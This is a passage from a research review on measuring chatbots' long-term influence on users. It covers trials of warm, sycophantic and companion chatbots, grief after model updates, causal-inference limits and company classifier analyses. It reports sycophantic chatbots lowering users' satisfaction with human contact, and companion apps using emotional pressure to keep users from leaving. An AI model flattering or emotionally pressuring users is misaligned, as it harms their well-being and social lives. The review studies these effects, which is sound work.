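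The evidence on liking is solid because it comes from about 37,500 ratings that participants gave straight after using the chatbot. The evidence on wanting is much weaker. The weekly statement is about sadness that something is over, which is different from wanting more of it. People can feel sad at the end of a holiday without planning another. The statement would also pick up regret at the end of a paid routine that 93.2% of participants said they enjoyed. Because the main classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, someone whose liking fell slightly and who felt a little sad in the last week could count as showing signs of dependency.

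One item in the weekly survey, on whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, comes closer to measuring wanting. The researchers pooled the answers with answers to a question about following the AI's advice. Relationship-seeking raised the combined score by 2.71 points, less than half its effect on sadness.

The researchers also tried to observe behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately for the same pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and these people had reported much more separation distress than the rest. But goodbyes were also common among people with the coldest chatbot, 15.8% of whom felt more negative about it afterwards. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold chatbots, so some people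 may have said goodbye just to be polite.

The strongest sign of wanting is that people who had used relationship-seeking AI for a month rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. However, the rating measures only what people said they intended to do, recorded on the last day. A better test would let people keep using the chatbot and count how many do.

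### A companion against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran a small version of that test. They randomly assigned 183 online participants, from the United States and elsewhere, to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded timed screenshots to prove they had done so. Of the 155 who finished, 130 answered a follow-up survey four weeks later. By then, 14 of the 65 in the Replika group (22%) had used the chatbot again, while 40 of the 65 in the games group (62%) had played the games again.

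This is evidence that not everyone who tries a companion quickly gets hooked. But six of those 14 people were still using Replika at the follow-up, and a low average can understate the importance of a few strongly attached users.

Unlike the four-week study, the trial randomly assigned some participants to play word games instead of using a chatbot. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The Replika group reported more desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but the difference had disappeared by the last day.

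The results make a large average effect unlikely, but with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest one. If Replika had changed loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison of groups this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

Guingrich and Graziano think the averages hide differences between people. Participants who began with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report larger effects on their social lives (0.52) and to rate those effects as more positive, but their scores on the social health questionnaire did not change to match. People who were lonelier at the start were no more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those the researchers classed as psychologically vulnerable did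 not report larger social effects than the rest. The correlation between seeing the chatbot as humanlike and reporting social effects doesn't show that one causes the other, because someone who enjoys treating a chatbot as a person may also be quick to credit it with social benefits.

### Three weeks of agreement

Replika differs from a word game in so many ways that comparing them can't identify which feature of a chatbot affects people. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied only how the chatbot responded to the user's views. They used the same version of GPT-4o to build a sycophantic chatbot that supported those views, a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one that argued back. In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one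 of these chatbots or to a group without AI. The people with chatbots had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

By the end, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those in the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This is a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which means that if satisfaction follows a bell curve, about 58% of the sycophantic group would fall below the neutral group's average, instead of 50%. Both groups preferred taking personal problems to friends and family over the AI, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller among people using the sycophantic chatbot. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

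The groups differed little on other outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups spent the same amount of time with other people and felt about as well understood by them, and the sycophantic group showed no less intellectual humility. The sycophantic chatbot made people feel better straight after a conversation, but the groups did not differ in emotional well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by an AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and participants with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. The explanation also fits an earlier experiment in the same paper, in which, after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a problem, people expected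 to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it.

The neutral chatbot was more neutral than most products because the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from its answers. They also chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The researchers tracked satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The results therefore show that people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied than those who used the neutral one, but not whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

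Although none of these chatbots kept any information from one conversation to the next, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots over the sessions, and more so by the sycophantic one. This growing sense of being understood can evidently come from repeated exposure alone. The main effects did not depend on people's personality, the strength of their social networks or their earlier trust in AI advice, which suggests they were not confined to an easily identified vulnerable group.

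People may choose a sycophantic chatbot anyway. In another of the paper's experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

### Heavier use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

In these three studies, the researchers largely decided how much people used the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab set only a minimum in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomised whether participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one, and whether participants talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

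These differences had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to spend more time using ChatGPT, whatever their group, tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to show more dependence and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper, also links the heaviest use with signs of dependence.

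Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations are small, with coefficients of at most about 0.06. People also chose how long they used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, which limits what their trial can show about the effect of using ChatGPT at all. Across all the groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Either change might have happened anyway, because of the season or because people answer a questionnaire differently when they see it again. The trial also found no difference between voice and text, but both might have had the same effect.

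### Grief when a company changes the system

A month of measurements can miss an attachment that becomes visible only when something goes wrong. Companies have created such moments by changing their products. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o. De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for the two products in the 30 days before and after each change, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) in the *Harvard Gazette*.

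Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, the rise in negative posts about Replika lasted close to a month.

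Customers also complain when a company spoils a product they merely enjoy, so to separate grief from disappointment, researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, or a favourite app, brand, game character, car or pet. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than any of the other technologies, and to mourn only a pet more. Replika users also felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships.

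De Freitas concludes that people form real attachments to AI companions, and adds that an app can make users feel responsible for it. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, for example by suggesting that the companion existed only for the user. This offers another explanation for the goodbyes in the four-week trial. Someone might say goodbye because they need the AI's company, or because leaving without a word feels unkind.

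The Reddit evidence has limits. People who post on a forum about a chatbot are more likely than others to be heavy users, and those with a grievance have more reason to post after an update. Words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

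The same pattern appears in other products. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions across several platforms, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards. In each case, a company changed something for many people at once, and the harm depended on what the system had come to mean to each of them. Losing a feature of Replika felt like losing a partner to people who had used it as one, but not to those who had used it as a toy.

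### Where the trials agree and differ

| Trial | Length and size | What the researchers compared | Changes they detected | Outcomes without a detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 2,028 people | Warm and cold chatbots, with and without memory | More sadness at parting and more interest in AI companionship with warm chatbots | Emotional and social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 1,364 people | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Less satisfaction with human contact and more inclination to ask the AI for advice with the sycophantic chatbot | Time with others, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility |
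| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, 981 people | Text and two kinds of voice, and different topics | None between the randomised groups | Loneliness, time with others, dependence, problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks, 183 people | Replika and word games | A temporary rise in the desire for company with Replika | Loneliness, social health |

The most consistent result is that using one chatbot rather than another for a few weeks makes little difference to people's general well-being. However, De Freitas describes experiments in which a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger, although the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. He also cites a six-week study in which students with a companion designed for wellness reported less loneliness than students without it. A system built to improve well-being may help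 where a generally friendly one does not.

Changes in how people regard the AI are larger and depend heavily on its manner. Warmth made people see it as a friend, and agreeing with them made it more attractive as a source of advice. Both effects appeared even when the AI had no memory. But not every change of manner matters, since the different voices in the ChatGPT trial had no such influence on dependence.

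The trials had mixed results on whether people feel better understood by an AI over time. That feeling declined over four weeks with the steered Llama but grew over three weeks with GPT-4o, and closeness grew in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the mixed results. It is too early to treat either a fading or a deepening bond with an AI as normal.

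It is also unclear who is most affected. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as humanlike reported larger effects, but psychologically vulnerable people did not. In the sycophancy study, personality and social networks made no difference. The large groups in Kirk and colleagues' trial clearly included people who changed in opposite ways. Researchers can describe this variation afterwards, but they can't yet reliably predict how a new user will be affected.

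### From assigned weeks to chosen years

All four trials paid people to use a chatbot that many of them would not have chosen. In a survey before the four-week trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so every day. The trials' averages may therefore understate the effects on people who seek out an AI companion and talk to it for hours. They may also overstate some effects, because people who dislike a chatbot ordinarily stop using it.

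No one can safely extrapolate the trends either. If the engagement advantage of warm chatbots had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared a little over two weeks after the trial ended, and people would then have begun to prefer cold ones. That may happen, or the trend may level off. The difference in advice-seeking between sycophantic and neutral chatbots appeared early and then held steady, but that is no better a guide to the effects of a year's use.

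Surveys can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship on Character.AI with lower well-being about a year later, but its participants chose how much to use the chatbot. A trial can also recruit people who already use AI by choice and randomly assign some to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned existing users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, with a coefficient of −0.099 (p = 0.028).

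This is the best of these designs for finding out what habitual use does, because it tests the use people have already adopted. Its result suggests a harm that the trials of assigned use did not detect. However, the participants knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or two weeks, and people who expect a break to do them good may report that it has. Two weeks without AI also can't undo or reveal everything that years of use may have changed, such as a friendship that lapsed or a skill that someone never learned.

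## Why influence on one person is hard to establish

Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for two years may have fewer friends than before. To tell whether the companion caused this, researchers would have to know what would have happened to the same person over those two years without it, or with a different AI. Nobody can observe this outcome, called the counterfactual, and every substitute for it has weaknesses.

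### The life that did not happen

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, some from the people affected and others from people who knew them, such as a parent or partner. ChatGPT featured in 126 of them. Researchers can learn from such reports about a harm nobody had thought to look for, but they can't tell whether a particular person would have become ill without the chatbot.

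A chatbot's effect on a person also depends on what the person would have done instead. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, who randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot could therefore be a poor choice for a student who would otherwise have talked to someone, but make little difference to one who would have written in a journal.

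*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect trial cannot fully establish how a treatment affects each person. Each person has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the treatment and *Y*(0) without it, and the effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Suppose half of the users given chatbot A do well, and so do half of those given chatbot B. Switching everyone from A to B may affect nobody, or it may help half of them and harm the other half. Any harmed share from 0 to 50% fits the data, however many people take part. Kallus concludes that an average effect of zero does not show that a change is harmless.

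### Loneliness before and after the chatbot

Without random assignment, researchers also have to work out whether the AI use or its supposed effect came first. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform of chatbots that play characters. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. People who named companionship reported lower well-being, but more intensive use in general went with higher well-being.

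Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show which came first, or whether something else, such as illness, led to both. The title of the university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), favours the idea that the chatbot does the damage, but the survey can't establish that.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They checked whether changes in chatbot use predicted loneliness four months later, and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, isolated people later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who used them more later felt more isolated. With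 a broader measure of social connection, they found only that less connected people turned to chatbots.

Dunn's explanation is that a sense of isolation shifts more easily than a person's settled view of their social life. But a single question is a less reliable measure, and the analyses were exploratory, so the result may be partly due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

Asking the same people repeatedly helps because an effect can't come before its cause, but it doesn't rule out a third factor. Someone slowly becoming depressed might turn to a chatbot in March and feel more isolated in July, with neither causing the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers asked about major events such as moving house or having a child. A breakup tended to lower social connection four months later but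 did not lead to more chatbot use. That makes breakups less likely to be the third factor, but a gradual decline in someone's health would not appear on a list of events.

In surveys, lasting differences between people can also look like changes within a person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on students surveyed three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. Yet feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a model that separates a student's own changes from stable differences between students, but it did not converge on an answer. Both results may therefore partly reflect what kind of student relies on a chatbot.

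### Who comes back a year later

Studies lose more participants the longer they last. For *Living with AI Companions*, researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37%, returned. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. These departures made up 59.54% of the original group, about 704 people, and nearly everyone still on Prolific returned.

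People who returned for the follow-up still differed from those who did not. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in how intensively people initially used the chatbots, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in initial well-being. The follow-up therefore underrepresented the heaviest users, who matter most to a study of sustained use, and overrepresented people with low initial well-being.

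The researchers addressed this with a Heckman correction. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from what they knew at the start, such as age, well-being, intensity of use and the number of tasks completed on Prolific. They converted that chance into the inverse Mills ratio, which is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. They added this ratio to the equations for well-being, on the reasoning that these people probably had an unmeasured motive for returning. If that motive also affects well-being, the added term can account for its effect.

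This method can correct a bias that follows the statistical pattern it assumes. It works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their well-being. The number of past Prolific tasks is the closest candidate here, because a one-standard-deviation increase doubled the odds of returning and the researchers left it out of the well-being equations. But people who spend many hours on paid online tasks may also have less time for friends, which could affect their well-being.

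No correction can recover what happened to the 743 people who did not return. Suppose a companion drew a few users into a crisis and they stopped doing online surveys. If nothing in their first answers had set them apart, the correction would not reveal them. The researchers acknowledge that it can't remove bias from unobserved factors.

Timing is another weakness of the study. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through how intensively they used them at the follow-up, which the researchers measured in the same survey as well-being. People who were unhappy that month may simply have used the chatbots more. As a check, the researchers replaced follow-up use with simulated mixtures of early and late use. The link with lower well-being remained but weakened as they gave more weight to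 early use.

### What people report and what their records contain

People can also be wrong about their own use. In the five-day trial of personalised advice, participants whose chatbot had memory disclosed more but did not report deeper conversations. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found a similar gap over a much longer period. They asked 52 people how they used ChatGPT or Claude, then had a language model label 140,834 of their messages, the oldest from December 2022. They looked for requests for the AI to make a judgement or decision on a personal matter, such as "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" Participants made these requests more often than they had reported, and many were surprised and unhappy to find out.

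The gap is even wider in the Character.AI survey. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main use, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots. Of the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that Zhang and colleagues classed as companionship. These figures measure different things, since a person can have one such conversation and still use the platform mainly for entertainment. Some of the conversations were also role-play. Even so, sorting users by their stated purpose would put many people with companion-like chats in the wrong group.

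Chat records also have a selection problem, because people who share their chats can differ from those who don't. According to the supplementary tables of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, people who shared their chats used the chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being than those who did not, but were more willing to confide in the chatbots.

Records can also show a change over time when no individual has changed. In the donated messages that Cheng and colleagues studied, requests for judgements and decisions became a larger share of personal questions over time. But the set of donors also changed, because some had started using AI later than others, so the researchers compared each person with their own earlier messages. They found that the odds of a personal question being such a request still rose by about 40% a year. As a share of all messages, these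 requests stayed roughly flat, partly because people asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often.

This comparison is good evidence that these 52 people changed, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the models also changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026.

### A system that changes during the study

Companies replace models without consulting the researchers who are studying their users. *Living with AI Companions* could not establish whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation policies between the study's two surveys, or what effect any changes had. Brief changes are even easier to miss. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after three days, so surveys four months apart could easily group people who had used it heavily with people who had never used it.

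*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) catalogues disruptions to AI companions, including four cases in which a company changed the underlying model while the companion stayed available. On one platform's feedback thread, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. A survey would record a year of use as time with one companion, even if a model change had in effect replaced it with another partway through.

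Users also adapt to such changes. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that many people changed how they spoke to their AI companions to avoid refusals. If a user became more guarded after GPT-5 arrived, a researcher could mistake a reaction to the update for the long-term effect of having a companion.

Researchers can avoid this by running their own chatbot on a fixed model. For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4.1, gave it to people who already had AI companions, and compared how they responded to it and to their own companions over four weeks. This gave the researchers control over the system, but it was unclear how much they could learn from a generic prototype about a companion someone had chosen and shaped.

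### People who know they are being watched

Taking part in a study can itself change behaviour. In *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measured this among 572 people who let researchers collect their Facebook posts. They used each person's posts from before joining, an average of 82 months' worth, to forecast what that person would have posted over the next 100 days, then compared the forecast with the actual posts. To check that the method did not find changes regardless of the date, they repeated the analysis with 150 random earlier dates and almost never found a significant difference.

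The researchers had sorted people into five groups by personality and other traits, and some groups reacted in opposite directions. In the first two weeks, two groups posted 44% and 26% less than forecast, then moved back towards their usual level. Two other groups posted 36% and 70% more than forecast in the first two weeks, and 17% and 24% more over the full 100 days. A single average would have hidden much of this difference. Most people also used fewer first-person pronouns, which suggests that they shared less about themselves.

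Many people talk to a chatbot because it seems private, whereas Facebook posts already have an audience. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) argues that people who suspect someone is recording them may stop confiding in the chatbot. There is little direct evidence of this so far. *I, Robot?* (2025), which describes seven months of logging conversations to build a personalised AI speech aid, reports growing self-censorship in the first two weeks. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of app use, cites evidence that people largely forget about monitoring software, but its own data could not show how much monitoring had affected its participants.

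Researchers watch every group in a randomised trial, so the comparison between groups can still be fair. But participants know that someone may read their chats, and they may confide less as a result. If a chatbot's influence depends on what people confide in it, a trial could underestimate that influence.

### Effects that arrive late or reach other people

A trial that lasts a month can't detect a change that takes five years. Dunn points out that people often feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, which is easy to test, but that this doesn't mean the chatbot is good for them in the long run. By the time a study long enough to find out had finished, the products it tested would probably no longer exist.

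Influence can also spread beyond the user. *Living with AI Companions* notes that when someone spends time with an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. Researchers who randomise individuals normally assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. If the friend were in the control group, the companion would make both people lonelier, and the difference between the groups would understate the harm.

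### What standard tests of a model leave out

The safety tests that companies run on their models leave out the user, which avoids most of these problems but also means the tests can't measure influence. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three faults in such tests.

Most tests are static, meaning they score a model's reply to a single prompt. They miss harm that builds up through replies that are each acceptable, like the growing distrust in Li and colleagues' example, and behaviour that appears only after several turns. For example, models express selfhood and emotion disproportionately later in a conversation. Even a test with many turns can leave out the passage of time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who refers to depressive thoughts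 ten times. In one conversation this might be curiosity about the subject, but across ten weekly sessions it is more worrying, even though the amount of text could be much the same.

In standard tests, researchers also treat the answers to a fixed set of prompts as what every user would get. But models mirror users' politics, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models also vary their refusals of dangerous requests according to the user's apparent identity and respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

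The last fault is weak construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure what it is supposed to. A test of an AI system's replies can detect manipulative wording or warmth, but it can't show whether the wording changed anyone's decision or the warmth made anyone dependent. To establish those effects, researchers have to measure how users decide and how dependent they become.

Easy-to-run static tests can still be useful. Once an experiment has linked a model's behaviour to a human outcome, a static test for that behaviour can stand in for measuring the outcome. The experiment on sycophancy and satisfaction with social life is a step towards such a link. Researchers would need to recheck the link as models and users change.

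### How an average hides a harmed minority

Suppose that an AI companion costs 1% of its users 20 points on a 100-point scale of well-being, and that the other 99% gain 0.3 points each. The average change is

0.01 × (−20) + 0.99 × 0.3 = −0.2 + 0.297 ≈ +0.1

The average user is slightly better off, but one in a hundred is much worse off. In a trial where 1,000 people use the companion, that is about ten people.

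It might seem easy to spot ten people who have each lost 20 points. But well-being also changes for other reasons, such as illness or bereavement. Suppose that without the companion these changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. In a control group of 1,000, about 23 people would then lose at least 20 points anyway. In the companion group the figure would be about 26, made up of five of the ten harmed people and 21 others. (The other five harmed people would have had some good luck too, and so lost less than 20 points overall.)

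Chance alone often produces a difference of three people between groups of this size. The difference in averages would not help either, because its margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way, nine times the effect. If one of the 26 asked whether the companion was to blame, the best answer would be that the chance is about one in five. Even that answer is possible only because the example specifies how many people the companion harmed.

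### What better trials can recover

Much larger samples would expose the harm in this example. The largest of the month-long trials had 2,028 participants. With 100,000 people in each group, about 2,600 companion users would suffer a large drop, compared with 2,275 in the control group, and chance would almost never produce that difference. Researchers would have to count large drops as well as compare averages, because the same trial could easily find a small but statistically significant average benefit.

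Researchers need fewer participants if they know who is at risk. Suppose the companion harms only people in the 5% of users with a particular psychiatric history, and one in five of them loses 20 points. The average for people with that history would fall by about 3.8 points. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would include only about 50 people with that history per group, so the margin of error for their average would be more than four points. If researchers recruited 200 of them per group, the margin would shrink to just over two points, and the trial would probably detect the harm.

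Researchers must choose the subgroup before they see the results. If they test 20 unrelated subgroups of a harmless product's users, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It is also difficult to know which subgroup to choose. In the Replika trial, for example, psychological vulnerability did not predict larger reported effects.

Traits recorded at the start can also narrow the range of possible harm that Kallus describes. In the example of chatbots A and B, half of users did well with each, so a switch from A to B might have harmed anywhere from none to half of them. Suppose that half of users began with many friends and half with few, and that with each chatbot, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second did well. In the first group, only 10% did badly with B, so the switch can have harmed at most 10%. In the second, only 10% did well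 with A, so the limit is also 10%. The overall limit therefore falls from 50% to 10%, although nobody can identify the people harmed.

Researchers can come closest to a counterfactual for one person by switching that person back and forth between two conditions. Someone might use an assistant with memory on for some weeks and off for others, in a random order, and rate their mood every day. With enough switches, the average difference in mood between the on and off weeks estimates the effect on that person. This method suits effects that come and go quickly, such as the lift in mood after talking to a warm chatbot.

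Comparing periods with an assistant's memory on and off can understate or miss lasting influence, because effects from one period can carry over into the next. Suppose that memory lowers someone's mood by four points, and that half of this effect persists through the following period with memory off. The difference between the two periods is then only two points. If the whole effect persists, the difference is zero, so the comparison misses the effect when it is most durable. Leaving a gap between periods helps only if the effect fades during the gap, and a changed belief or a lost friendship may outlast the gap. The assistant's memory can also carry over, so unless researchers restore it to the same starting point each time, the person returns to a system that has more information about them than before.

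### Control, realism and reach

Mitchell and colleagues compare the three main ways to study long-term use. Their comparison suggests a trade-off between causal control, realism and reach (the number of people, length of time and range of situations a study can cover).

| Design | Causal control | Realism | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Strong, because random assignment isolates one feature of the AI | Limited, because people follow a schedule and know that researchers log their chats | Usually a few weeks, and only people willing to take part |
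| Field studies of ordinary use | Weak, because outside events can produce the same pattern | Strong, because people use the AI for their own purposes | Many users and long histories, but companies hold most of the data |
| Simulations with artificial users | Strong over the set-up, but with no real person in it | Weak, because artificial users drift into unrealistic or stereotyped behaviour | Dangerous or future situations, but not risks absent from the model's training data |

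They recommend combining the designs, since each can make up for a weakness in another. Records of ordinary use might show that people consult friends less after months with an assistant, and a trial could then test whether a feature of the assistant causes this. The trial would still last only weeks, so researchers would have to judge whether the effect they found was the start of the longer trend.

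## Tracking influence from company records

The companies that run AI assistants hold most of the records that a field study of ordinary use would need. A provider has every conversation on its service, including those few users would share with a researcher. It has the whole memory behind a personalised answer, not just the summary that ChatGPT shows its users. It also knows which model wrote each reply. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, reports that about 60% of the conversations sampled used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

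The public sees little of what company records show. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have it. Awkward findings may stay inside the company. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report about a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers had warned that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

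Providers also lack some of the information they would need to track influence. OpenAI does not routinely collect facts such as a user's gender or earlier experience with AI. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so its researchers could not simply review a year of them.

### How software reads the conversations

Millions of private chats are too many for people to read, and few users would want a company's staff to read them. Companies instead use classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Here the classifier is a language model that answers a written question about each conversation.

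OpenAI's first set has 25 classifiers. One checks whether the assistant used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and the model outputs yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers run first, checking for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of these gives a positive result, the related classifiers among the other 20 check for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or an assistant expressing affection. The researchers work with the labels and publish totals, without reading the chats.

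Anthropic's tool, Clio, also recovers some of the content of conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' version, a small model first discards irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. A larger model rates the rest and describes the relevant behaviour in each. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words. Without seeing anyone's chat, the researchers could learn from one summary that people were asking for the exact wording of romantic messages and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. They found that the summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations.

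If one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200 and its errors are independent. It would flag 2% of harmless conversations with four messages and 39% of those with 100. Heavy users could look troubled just because they talk for longer. For its main analysis of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI had the model judge each conversation as a whole, which avoids this particular error.

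### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, reports that analysis and is the companion to the trial by OpenAI and MIT. Beginning in late 2024, the OpenAI team ran about 36 million classifications on more than three million conversations. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users by voice messages on at least one day.

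Power users' conversations triggered every classifier for emotional signs more often, and some more than twice as often. But among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, the typical user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

The company also surveyed both groups and received 2,333 replies from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Only a minority in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. The researchers could match survey answers to the classifiers' labels for about 400 people. ChatGPT used pet names in 11.2% of conversations with people who strongly agreed that it was a friend, and in 0.8% with people who strongly disagreed. This is some evidence that the labels reflect how users themselves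 see ChatGPT. However, the respondents were volunteers, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode had started out on phones.

Phang and colleagues also followed individual power users for up to three months. They attached each day's labels to an internal account number and fitted a straight line to each user's share of conversations showing each sign. Most lines were flat or fell, and a small group rose. This comes close to measuring a user's trajectory, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the rises. The falls are also hard to interpret, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, perhaps during an unusual week, and many would have drifted back to normal anyway.

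### OpenAI's weekly rates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for all of ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of both weekly users and messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including less explicit signs) |
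| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

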